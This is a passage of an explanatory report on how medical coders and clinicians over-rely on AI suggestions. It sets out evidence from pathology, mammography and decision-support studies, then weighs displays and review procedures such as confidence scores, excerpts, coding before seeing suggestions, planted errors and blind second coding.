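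Coders with either form of AI support took about 10 to 12 minutes per record, 30–40% less time than those working by hand. Senior coders' F1 score was above 0.93 with the full system and 0.72 without AI. Differences between individual coders could account for much of that gap, because different people used the system and worked by hand.

Senior and junior coders using the full system did better than the AI alone, so they must have corrected some of its errors or added codes it had missed. Interns also did much better with AI than without it, but they did worse than the AI alone. An intern who accepted every suggestion and added nothing would have matched the AI's score. The interns must therefore have rejected some correct codes or added wrong ones, so over-reliance can't fully explain their lower score.

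Gao and colleagues also report how often coders corrected mistakes, but these were vague, wrong or missing diagnoses in the record itself. Coders using the full system corrected about three times as many missing diagnoses as those working by hand. This doesn't measure how often coders accepted the AI's own errors.

### Why average accuracy can't reveal over-reliance

Two reviewers can have the same accuracy and treat wrong suggestions in completely different ways. Suppose both see 100 suggestions, of which 80 are right:

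| Reviewer | Correct result when the software is right | Correct result when the software is wrong | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80 |
| Checks everything, with some mistakes | 70 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80 |

Both reviewers are right 80% of the time, but the one who accepts everything adds nothing to the software's work. If the software got worse and only 50 of 100 suggestions were right, that reviewer's accuracy would fall to 50%. The other reviewer would still get about 69% right if they caught errors at the same rate as before.

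Comparisons of coders working with and without AI have the same problem. Suppose a coder working alone gets 60% of codes right, and software that is right 70% of the time raises the coder's accuracy to 70%. The coder may have accepted every suggestion, including all the wrong ones. To detect this, a trial needs to report the coder's accuracy separately for right and wrong suggestions.

### Indirect evidence from pathology

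Some studies of pathologists, who examine tissue for signs of disease, do separate these cases. These studies are only indirect evidence about coding, because pathologists judge images, while a coder can often settle a question by reading another sentence in the record.

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI estimate, explained by marked cells and example images. An answer counted as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true percentage, because 25% is the minimum needed for a common DNA test.

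In 38 of the 560 assisted readings, or about 7%, participants switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one. In another 29, they switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one. By this threshold, following the AI did slightly more harm than good, although participants' estimates were closer to the true percentage on average.

The 7% is 38 reversals out of all 560 readings, including those where the AI was right or the participant's first answer was already wrong. Bad advice couldn't overturn a correct answer in those readings, so the 7% isn't the chance that a person will accept a wrong suggestion. If only 100 of the readings had combined a correct first answer with a wrong AI estimate, 38 reversals would be a rate of 38%. However, some participants might have changed their answers after two weeks even without AI. The study can't show how many, because everyone worked without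 AI first.

The AI had about as much influence on the final estimates as the participants' own first answers. The average weight of advice was 0.51, on a version of the scale that runs from 0 to 1. Giving equal weight to two independent estimates can be sensible if they are equally good, but participants also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, though not as far.

Another study used a screen more like those in coding software. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) asked eight pathologists to diagnose 115 tissue samples from the throat with and without AI. With AI, they saw a predicted diagnosis, a confidence percentage, a "high" or "low" confidence label and an optional heatmap.

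The AI helped overall. Without it, the pathologists missed invasive cancer in about 54 of 312 readings of cancer samples, and with it they missed 35. But in 19 of those 35 readings, the AI had missed the cancer too. These misses involved six samples, all with low confidence scores. Eight pathologists reading six samples makes 48 readings, so the same result can produce very different error rates:

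| What is counted | Rate |
|---|---|
| Cancers missed after a wrong prediction, out of all cancer readings | 19 of 312 (6%) |
| Cancers missed after a wrong prediction, out of readings with a wrong prediction | 19 of 48 (40%) |
| Cancers missed after a wrong prediction that the pathologist had found without AI, out of all cancer readings | 5 of 312 (1.6%) |

A hospital needs a figure like the 40% to estimate how many errors its reviewers would catch. The five reversals are the better measure of the harm the AI caused, because in the other 14 readings the pathologist had also missed the cancer without AI. Those samples may have been difficult.

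### Planted errors in mammography

The highest rates come from a study that planted errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

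| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced radiologists were wrong about 80% of the time after a wrong suggestion, and even very experienced ones were wrong more than half the time. The drop between the two columns doesn't measure how much harm wrong suggestions do compared with working alone, because correct suggestions may have raised the figures in the first column. Each radiologist also saw suggestions from a simulated product for only 50 images, whereas coders who use a tool for months might learn where it tends to fail.

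*Black Box Warning* cites an older study from everyday practice, which looked at heart tracings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Doctors accepted the wrong label in about a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment. This acceptance rate is well below the mammography results, which suggests that no single figure from medicine can be used to estimate how often coders accept wrong suggestions.

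### Doctors with faulty AI advice

Language models can explain a wrong answer fluently, which might make it more convincing. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes this as plausible but found no study that tested it directly. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized trial in which doctors using a language model showed significant automation bias, a tendency to follow its advice even when it was wrong, but doesn't give the size of the effect.

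*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis task with 223 health professionals. They were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no advice. Correct advice reportedly made an accurate decision ten times as likely. That figure probably refers to odds, since a probability above 10% cannot increase tenfold.

Doctors can also underuse good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomized study in which access to GPT-4, an older model, didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. Such trials are a reason not to assume that people will accept whatever a language model suggests.

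*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that found no sign that doctors copied the chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely tell whether a doctor's notes came from a consultation with or without the chatbot's help, and the content of the two sets of notes didn't differ significantly in areas such as diagnosis and treatment. This is evidence against widespread copying, but the comparison could easily miss a few cases in which a doctor followed bad advice. The doctors' task also differed from that of coders, who confirm or reject a list of suggestions.

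### What an override rate can show

Hospitals don't need a trial to calculate their override rate, the share of suggestions that reviewers change or reject. Coding software can record it automatically. Combined with an independent estimate of how many suggestions are wrong, it gives a minimum for the errors that get through:

uncorrected errors ≥ share of suggestions that are wrong − override rate

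If 10% of suggestions are wrong and reviewers override 4%, at least 6% of all suggestions are wrong and remain uncorrected. This minimum assumes that every override fixes an error. In practice, reviewers also reject correct codes or replace one wrong code with another. For 1,000 suggestions, 100 of them wrong, 40 overrides could produce any of these results:

| Overrides that fix an error | Errors left | Share of errors caught |
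|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 40% |
| 30 | 70 | 30% |
| 20 | 80 | 20% |
| 0 | 100 | 0% |

The reviewers therefore catch at most 40% of the errors. In the earlier example, a review costs $3 and an error costs $60. If reviewers caught 40% of errors, it would be cheaper to release a code without review when it had more than an 87.5% chance of being right. A hospital that assumed reviewers caught every error would set the threshold at 95% and pay for many reviews that cost more than they save.

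The estimate of wrong suggestions has to come from people who code a sample of cases without seeing the software's list. If the hospital counted only overridden suggestions as wrong, it would get an error rate of 4% and conclude that its reviewers had caught every error. The estimate is also less precise when the sample is small. If independent coders find 50 errors in 500 suggestions, the true error rate could plausibly be between about 7.4% and 12.6%. With an override rate of 4%, the minimum share of suggestions that were wrong but accepted would then be between 3.4% and 8.6%.

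A high override rate doesn't prove that reviewers are catching errors. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues' accuracy figures imply that their AI was wrong about 41 of the 115 samples, or 36%. The pathologists disagreed with the AI in 32% of readings, so the formula gives a minimum of 4% of readings with uncorrected errors. But only around 30% of those disagreements corrected an AI mistake, so by these figures AI errors remained uncorrected in about a quarter of all readings.

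If reviewers override more suggestions than there are wrong ones, the formula gives a minimum of zero, which can't show whether they missed any errors. The formula also excludes codes the software never suggested. A hospital could estimate those omissions from the same independent sample by counting the correct codes that neither the software nor the reviewer included.

### Time pressure

Reviewers seem to rely more on software when they are short of time. Rosbach and colleagues gave participants a ten-second countdown for half of the images, and the average weight of advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Participants overturned correct answers equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 readings each. When they did, their estimates were an average of 28 percentage points from the truth with the countdown and 19 without it, but this difference is uncertain because there were so few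 reversals.

A countdown poorly imitates the time pressure on coders at work, which comes from the number of cases still waiting. The time per case varies widely between countries. Dai and colleagues report an average of 22 minutes for an inpatient record in Taiwan, Gao and colleagues estimate 32 to 34 minutes per case in China, and Dong and colleagues give seven to eight minutes for Scotland. Cases and duties differ, but Scottish coders clearly have less time to question a suggestion.

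Reviewers probably also accept more wrong suggestions when the codes are hard to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people rely on AI more when its output is harder to verify. A reviewer can confirm high blood pressure from one line in a note. To check N17.0, a code for kidney failure, the reviewer has to find the cause of the failure, which may be in a different document. Under time pressure, reviewers may be most likely to accept the detailed codes that software often gets wrong.

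### Experience

Experienced people generally resist wrong advice better, but they still accept some of it. In the mammography study, very experienced radiologists who were given a wrong suggestion were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, reliance on the AI fell by about 0.06 on the 0-to-1 scale for each step up through four levels of experience.

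Specialist knowledge also affected how serious the errors were. When the AI missed a cancer in Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues' study, two less experienced or non-specialist pathologists followed it despite its low confidence score and diagnosed harmless or mildly abnormal tissue. One specialist rejected a prediction of mild abnormality and chose severe abnormality, which was closer but still missed the cancer. This could be anchoring, or the sample may have been hard to interpret.

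Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have checked a suggestion carefully. Participants in Rosbach and colleagues' study were more confident with AI than without it, and those who felt more confident while using the AI also relied on it more. A coder's confidence in a code may come partly from having seen the AI suggest it.

There is little evidence on how experience affects coders. In Gao and colleagues' study, senior coders did best with AI, but there were very few of them. In the Taiwan trial, coders with less than ten years' experience were less satisfied with the AI than the most senior ones. The trial didn't measure whether dissatisfied coders checked suggestions more carefully or accepted them to finish sooner.

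### Quotas

A quota can encourage coders to accept wrong suggestions because accepting usually takes less time than overriding. A coder can accept a code with one click, but rejecting it may require reading more of the record, looking up an alternative and perhaps sending the doctor a question. If managers count only finished cases, a coder who stops to correct errors will look less productive than one who accepts them.

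Faster software can make this worse if managers raise the quota. A coder who handles 60 cases a day at seven and a half minutes each would have to handle about 111, at about four minutes each, if the hospital used all of Easy-ICD's 46% time saving for extra cases. Easy-ICD's volunteers worked at their own pace on notes from one department, so they may be less accurate under such a quota.

None of the three coding trials varied the quota, so its effect on how often coders accept wrong codes is unknown. A hospital could look for signs of a problem by comparing override rates at the start and end of a shift, or on quiet and busy days. If the cases are similar but overrides fall from 6% to 3% when the queue is long, coders are probably checking less. An independent review of cases from both periods could show whether coders accepted more wrong codes when the queue was long.

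## Which displays and review procedures improve scrutiny?

A hospital whose coders accept more wrong codes on busy days can change what the screen shows or the order in which coders work, or recheck their decisions afterwards. Researchers have tested many screen designs, mostly on tasks unlike medical coding, such as judging product reviews or solving mazes. The most useful experiments report separate results for cases where the AI was wrong, because average accuracy can hide over-reliance.

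### Showing a confidence score

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. For each of 40 people, participants answered first, then saw information from the AI and chose between their own answer and the AI's. Half of the participants saw a well-calibrated confidence score, worded as how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

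Without the confidence score, participants switched to the AI's answer about equally often whether it was almost certainly right or about as likely to be wrong as right. With the score, they switched much more often when the AI's confidence was above 80%. The score made little difference below 80%, although participants seemed slightly more wary when confidence was under 60%. The score therefore encouraged them to accept confident predictions more than it led them to question doubtful ones.

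Showing confidence scores didn't improve accuracy. The AI was right 75% of the time and participants working alone were right 65% of the time, but both had trouble with the same cases. So when a low score led someone to keep their own answer, that answer was usually no better than the AI's. Coders may benefit more because they can look for the answer in the record when they doubt a suggestion, while these participants had nothing else to consult.

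Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues later found a similar pattern among specialists when they showed pathologists a diagnosis with a score and a heatmap. The pathologists' kappa rose from 0.73 to 0.81 on high-confidence samples but hardly changed on low-confidence samples (0.52 without AI and 0.53 with it). The pathologists also downgraded 15 cancers that the AI had identified correctly, even though 12 of those predictions had high confidence.

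Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues suggest a pop-up alert for low-confidence predictions but didn't test one. Coders who saw such alerts dozens of times a day might start to dismiss them unread, especially if most of the flagged codes turned out to be right.

### Adding highlighted text to the score

Many coding screens combine a score with an excerpt. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested a similar combination with 1,626 online workers. Participants decided whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and a short written argument for the LSAT.

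The AI was about as accurate as an unassisted person, so copying it would not have made participants much more accurate. On beer reviews, participants were right 82% of the time alone and 89% with the AI's answer and confidence score, while the AI alone was right 84% of the time. When highlights were added to the score, participants were right 88% of the time. Explanations didn't significantly improve overall accuracy on the other two tasks either.

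These averages combine opposite effects. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, an explanation of the AI's answer helped people when the answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong. On book reviews, people who saw the explanation did about five percentage points better when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the AI's mistakes on book reviews were so obvious that participants learned to trust it less.

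If the AI calls a review positive and highlights its opening praise, a reader might stop there and miss the disappointment at the end. A coder could make the same mistake by reading "pneumonia, start antibiotics" without opening the later note that says "pneumonia unlikely".

Bansal and colleagues tried to prevent this by also highlighting text for the opposite answer when the AI's confidence was below its median. That half of the reviews contained seven of the AI's eight errors, so the score identified the risky cases well. Participants agreed with the AI less often on these reviews, but their overall accuracy didn't rise, perhaps because the extra highlights gave them reasons for doubt but didn't show which answer was right. Contrary evidence could be more useful to coders, because a note that the doctor ruled out pneumonia can settle the question, whereas a reader of a mixed review still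 has to weigh the praise against the complaints.

### Explanations for clinicians

Clinicians may not recognise a faulty explanation even when it points to something irrelevant. In a trial published in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave hospital clinicians in 13 US states nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. The trial measured how accurately they diagnosed pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

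The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that models the researchers had deliberately biased seriously reduced clinicians' accuracy. Explanations showing that these models relied on irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, didn't help the clinicians recover.

This result suggests that reviewers may miss bad reasoning even when a screen shows them faithful excerpts. It may not apply directly to coding, because the word "furosemide" is easier for a coder to interpret than a coloured area on an X-ray. Each clinician also saw only nine cases, and so had much less chance to notice a repeated error than a coder has over months of work.

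Explanations have added little in other medical studies too. A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with its prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap wasn't statistically significant. The review rated only eight studies (15.7% of those it assessed) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, a survey, 97 clinicians rated heatmaps as trustworthy and easy to understand, but people can trust a display that doesn't make them more accurate.

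### Sources beside a language model's answer

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when a language model gave sources, people relied less on its wrong answers and more appropriately on its correct ones. Worthless sources or broken links would presumably not help, according to the paper.

A source lets people check an answer against something the model didn't write. In medical coding, a link that opens the signed note at the relevant sentence does this better than a copied excerpt without the link.

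The paper also identifies inconsistencies as a cue that a language model's answer may be unreliable. These can be contradictions within one answer or different answers to the same question. Coding software could show the reviewer when repeated runs on the same note give different codes, such as I63.9 and Z86.73 for the 2019 stroke.

### Fok and Weld's argument about verification

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) could explain why sources helped when highlights mostly hadn't. It argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the AI's answer. For example, if the AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer from the highlighted text alone. But highlighted praise in a film review can't confirm that the review is positive, because the rest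 of it may be negative.

Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier studies and checked them for complementary performance, which means that a person working with the AI does better than either does alone. They judged that the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer in five of the 29, and all five showed complementary performance. Three of the other 24 also did, but in those three, showing the AI's answer and confidence score without an explanation had the same effect.

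The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, after the results were published. Someone else might have classified a few of the tests differently, and five successes are a small number to base a theory on.

Even perfect verification has limits, because a coder who knows that a suggestion is wrong still has to find the right code. Suppose the software is right with probability a, and the coder working alone with probability h. If the coder accepts every correct suggestion and codes the other cases alone, then

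accuracy = a + (1 − a) × h

With a = 0.7 and h = 0.8, accuracy is 0.94. But the cases the software gets wrong are often harder for people too, as they were in the census experiment. If the coder is right on only half of those cases, accuracy falls to 0.85.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran one of the five successful tests, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, and registered most of their predictions in advance. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the effort of accepting it, and will often skip the check if checking an explanation takes as much work as solving the problem.

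In their five studies, 731 online participants had to find which of four exits connected to the start of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, and others also saw the AI's path to it. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

Highlighting the path reduced how often people accepted wrong answers in the largest mazes (50 squares on each side), but not clearly in small and medium ones. A person can solve a small maze almost as quickly as they can check someone else's route, but following a coloured line through a large maze is much quicker than searching for the exit.

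The format of the path also affected how often people accepted wrong answers. When the path appeared as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong answers about as often as when they saw no path. In a small exploratory study, the path changed colour where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

People also checked more carefully when a right answer earned them more money. Raising the bonus from one cent to 50 cents per maze led them to accept fewer wrong answers. A better display may not be enough if reviewers have a quota that rewards only speed.

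The maze task suited explanations unusually well because anyone who looked carefully at the path could always see an error. A reviewer shown only the excerpt "heart failure", cut from "possible heart failure", can't see what is wrong. To make the coding error as visible as a path drawn through a maze wall, the software would have to mark the word "possible" and state that outpatient rules don't allow a code for a possible diagnosis.

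### Which codes can an excerpt help to check?

By this reasoning, an excerpt should help most when the note is long and the doctor states the diagnosis plainly in one place. A coder may need time to find "hypertension, well controlled" in a 1,600-word discharge summary, but only seconds to confirm it once they see it. The same excerpt adds little to a three-line note, which the coder can read in full. An excerpt is much less useful when the evidence is scattered or missing.

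| What the reviewer has to settle | What would settle it | Is one excerpt enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the patient have high blood pressure? | The doctor's statement in the assessment | Usually |
| Is the stroke current? | The full line, with "history of" and the year | Yes, if the software doesn't shorten it |
| Did tubular necrosis cause the kidney failure? | A statement of the cause, perhaps in another document | Only if the software found that document |
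| Does the doctor still suspect pneumonia at discharge? | The latest mention, compared with earlier ones | Rarely |
| Did the software miss a condition? | The rest of the record | No |

Checking an excerpt may also show that a code is right but not that it is wrong. Fok and Weld note that a path that runs through a maze wall doesn't prove that the exit is unreachable, because another path may exist. Similarly, a reviewer who rejects a heart failure code because its excerpt says only "furosemide" could be rejecting a correct suggestion, since the doctor may have named the disease elsewhere in the record.

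Choosing between similar codes is a different task from confirming one. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits in which the user must find the nearest. They expect that showing the path to one exit wouldn't help much, while showing the shortest path to each exit would. They didn't test this, but it suggests that a reviewer choosing between N17.0 and N17.9 needs to see the text relevant to both codes.

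Fok and Weld also discuss software that presents evidence for and against several options without recommending any. For the 2019 stroke, the coder would see the possible codes with none suggested, which would remove the anchor. Reviewing them would take longer than clicking "accept", so a hospital might use this display only for codes that are often confused.

How much these displays help depends on the reviewer's knowledge. An intern who doesn't know that coding rules treat a "possible" diagnosis differently for inpatients and outpatients can read a perfect excerpt and still accept the wrong code. Showing the relevant rule beside the excerpt would make checking easier for that intern, but it might distract an expert.

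### Coding before seeing the suggestion

If a better display isn't enough, a hospital can make coders do some of the work before the software influences them. Psychologists call such steps cognitive forcing. Instruction alone seems a poor substitute. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues gave pathologists a written guide and a video tutorial, but some still followed low-confidence predictions that were wrong. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues, 2023) cites a trial in which training medical students in cognitive forcing strategies didn't reduce their diagnostic errors.

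Bach and colleagues also describe an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues with 19 radiologists. Radiologists who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less often, and found it less helpful, than those who saw the X-ray and the findings together. The two procedures took about the same time. Bach and colleagues don't separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong, so the lower agreement doesn't show whether the radiologists' decisions improved.

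People who answer before seeing the AI's suggestion may become attached to their first answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered a question, then saw the AI's answer and finally its explanation. The researchers had told them that the AI was historically right about 76% of the time, but participants were right only 49.8% of the time after seeing its answer. If the AI was equally accurate in the experiment, they would have done much better by accepting every answer. Seeing the explanation made them more confident but did not improve their accuracy, which was then 48.8%.

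Participants who were surer of their first answer were less likely to accept a conflicting one. Each extra point on the confidence scale reduced the odds of acceptance by about 42%. The reported statistics imply a sample of only about 27 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but other research shows similar resistance. Rosbach and colleagues cite evidence that people typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice.

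Vasconcelos and colleagues summarise an earlier study with a similar trade-off. Forcing steps, such as a wait before the AI's explanation appeared, made people accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A hospital that chose a screen based on coders' preferences could therefore pick one that they perform worse with.

In Bach and colleagues' study, six Danish eye specialists had mixed views of a prototype that added three steps to their AI tool, including justifying a decision and considering the opposite conclusion. Some thought the steps would keep them focused during a long day, while others doubted that their accuracy could improve. Many worried about the extra time and saw more value in the steps for complex cases. These are opinions about a prototype, so they don't show whether the steps prevent errors.

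Time is a larger problem for coders than it was for Fogliato's radiologists. A radiologist has to look at the X-ray either way, but a coder who works first and checks the suggestions afterwards loses most of the time the software could save. In the Easy-ICD trial, the median time for a long note was 270 seconds without the tool and 121.5 seconds with it. If coders needed another 30 seconds to compare their own codes with the suggestions, a long note would take 300 seconds, longer than without the tool.

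Using the procedure on only one case in ten would add much less time, raising the average for a long note from about 122 seconds to 139. The hospital could pick those cases at random or concentrate on complex ones, where the Danish doctors expected the most benefit.

A coder who lists a patient's conditions before seeing the software's suggestions may include one that the software missed. Excerpts can't offer this benefit, which depends on the coder keeping the extra code after seeing that the software left it out.

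### Withholding the score until the coder decides

A less expensive option is to show the suggestion and the record but hide the score until the coder has accepted or rejected the code. In Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's experiment, people saw the score only after giving their own answer, and it still affected whether they switched. They didn't compare this with showing the score first, so their results don't show that delaying the score is better.

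When a coder accepts a code with a low hidden score, the software could prompt the coder to open the full note before continuing. In the earlier example of 200 suggestions, the 60 with low scores included 27 of the 41 errors. At most 60 prompts would therefore cover about two-thirds of the errors, though coders might not correct all of them.

The other 14 errors had high scores. Showing a coder 0.95 after they accepted one of these wrong codes would only reassure them, so it may be better to reveal low scores and leave high ones hidden. Coders would soon learn that a hidden score is a high one, but they could infer this only after deciding on each code.

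Hiding scores also makes it harder for coders to decide what to review first. A coder with 20 suggestions and eight minutes has good reason to start with the doubtful ones. A hospital that wants coders to do this should show the scores from the beginning and rely on other checks to catch errors in high-scoring suggestions.

### Asking the reviewer to select the evidence

The software could also require coders to mark the text that justifies a code before accepting it. To mark support for I63.9 in the note about the 2019 stroke, a coder would have to read the line and might notice "history of". An auditor could also use the marked text to go straight from the code to the relevant part of the record.

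Asking coders to mark the text that supports a code is meant to make them pay attention to the record, but a coder can still mark the word "stroke" and move on. Bach and colleagues showed eye specialists a similar justification step, but they collected opinions about it and not error rates. If the software has already highlighted the word, selecting it may require no thought. The software should therefore hide its excerpt until the coder has chosen one, and then show both if they differ.

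Marking evidence also encourages people to look for support rather than contradiction. A coder who believes that a patient has pneumonia will find support in the admission note and stop looking. For codes where a later note often changes the diagnosis, the software could prompt the coder to mark the most recent mention of the disease instead. The coder would then find "pneumonia unlikely" if that was the doctor's latest assessment.

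The added time rises with the number of codes. If selecting a passage takes 15 seconds, a case with 12 codes needs three more minutes, a large part of the seven or eight minutes that a Scottish coder has for each case. A hospital could limit the requirement to codes that affect payment, have low scores or often fail audits. It could exempt plainly stated conditions such as high blood pressure, where selecting a passage would mostly add clicks.

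### Planting known errors

Researchers measure over-reliance by planting wrong suggestions, and a hospital could do the same during normal work. For example, the software could add a code once a day that the hospital knows is wrong and record whether the coder rejects it. The share of planted errors that coders reject estimates the share of real errors they catch. Telling coders immediately whether they caught a planted error could also remind them that the software makes mistakes.

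The book-review task in Bansal and colleagues' study offers indirect support for the reminder effect. Participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, and they said they ignored the AI most often on this task, where it made obvious mistakes. But coders who start to ignore the software may also reject correct codes more often, so the hospital should measure how often they reject both correct and incorrect codes.

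Planted errors are informative only if they resemble real ones. Almost any coder would reject a pregnancy code for an 80-year-old man, and a test made of such codes would overstate how many errors coders catch. A better test would use mistakes the software has made, such as coding an old stroke as acute, in notes where an expert has confirmed the correct code.

A coder who receives one planted code a day reviews about 20 a month. If the coder rejects 12 of them, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could be from about 36% to 81%. Ten coders would together review 200 planted codes, and if they rejected 120, the range would narrow to about 53–67%. The results are more useful for judging a department or a screen than for ranking individuals.

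Coders may reasonably object to a hidden test that makes their work harder, particularly if managers use the results to discipline them. The hospital can reduce that objection by announcing the practice, giving feedback privately and reporting only group results. It also has to remove every planted code before it sends the claim, because any code left in by mistake would be a false diagnosis created by the hospital.

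### Blind second coding of a random sample

A blind second coder reads the full record and assigns codes without seeing the software's suggestions or the first coder's decisions. The hospital then compares the two coders' results. This method uses real mistakes rather than planted ones, and it can find codes that both the software and the first coder missed.

The sample of codes that a hospital rechecks has to include high-confidence cases. Suppose a hospital submits 10,000 codes a month. If 8,000 have high scores and 3% of those are wrong, that is 240 errors. If the other 2,000 have low scores and 20% of those are wrong, that is another 400. A hospital that rechecked only the low-scoring codes would miss the 240 errors and would not notice if that number doubled after a software update.

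It can still check low scores more heavily, as long as it corrects for this in its estimates. Suppose it samples 300 high-scoring codes and finds 9 errors, and samples 200 low-scoring codes and finds 40. Dividing 49 errors by 500 codes would give an error rate of 9.8%, which is too high because low scores are over-represented in the sample. Weighting each band by its share of all codes gives the right answer:

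error rate = 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 20% = 6.4%

The same sample can also show what share of the wrong suggestions the first coders corrected, while the override rate gives only an upper limit.

Second coders also make mistakes. One who is right 90% of the time would wrongly dispute about 100 of every 1,000 correct codes. A third person therefore has to settle disagreements, preferably without knowing who or what proposed each code. Some disagreements will remain because the record is ambiguous, and the hospital should count those separately.

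Blind coding takes the most time of these checks because someone has to code each sampled case from the beginning. At 22 minutes per inpatient record, the average in the Taiwanese trial, 100 cases would take almost 37 hours, not counting the time needed to settle disagreements. At the Scottish pace, they would take about 12 and a half hours. Checking 100 cases doesn't correct any errors in the thousands of others, so the work is worthwhile only if the hospital uses the results to change its thresholds, training or software.

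### Monitoring time and overrides

Software can record how long reviewers spend on a case, whether they open the note, and how often they change a suggestion. These records cost almost nothing, cover every case, and are good for detecting extreme behaviour. For instance, Bansal and colleagues excluded participants who gave the same answer every time and those who typically took less than two seconds to judge a review, when the usual time was around 17 seconds.

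A short review time is harder to interpret when the reviewer is an expert. At 250 words a minute, reading a 1,627-word discharge summary takes about six and a half minutes. A coder who finishes in one minute hasn't read it all, but may have used the excerpts to find the right sentences in a simple case. Long times are ambiguous too, since a coder may have spent most of a ten-minute review on a phone call. In Fogliato's experiment, radiologists who gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's agreed with the AI less but took no longer, so review times would not have shown the difference.

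Targets for review time or override rates can make the records of both misleading. If managers require at least 30 seconds per code, coders can leave the screen open while they do something else. If managers expect coders to override 5% of suggestions, a coder who has found few errors late in the week has a reason to reject some correct codes. Hospitals should therefore avoid both kinds of target.

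The records are more useful for deciding which work to check. Suppose one coder accepts 99% of suggestions, while colleagues with similar cases accept 93%. The coder may be careless or may have received easier notes that week. A supervisor can find out by adding some of that coder's cases to the blind sample. These extra cases should be left out of the estimate for the whole department, because the supervisor picked them in response to an unusual acceptance rate.
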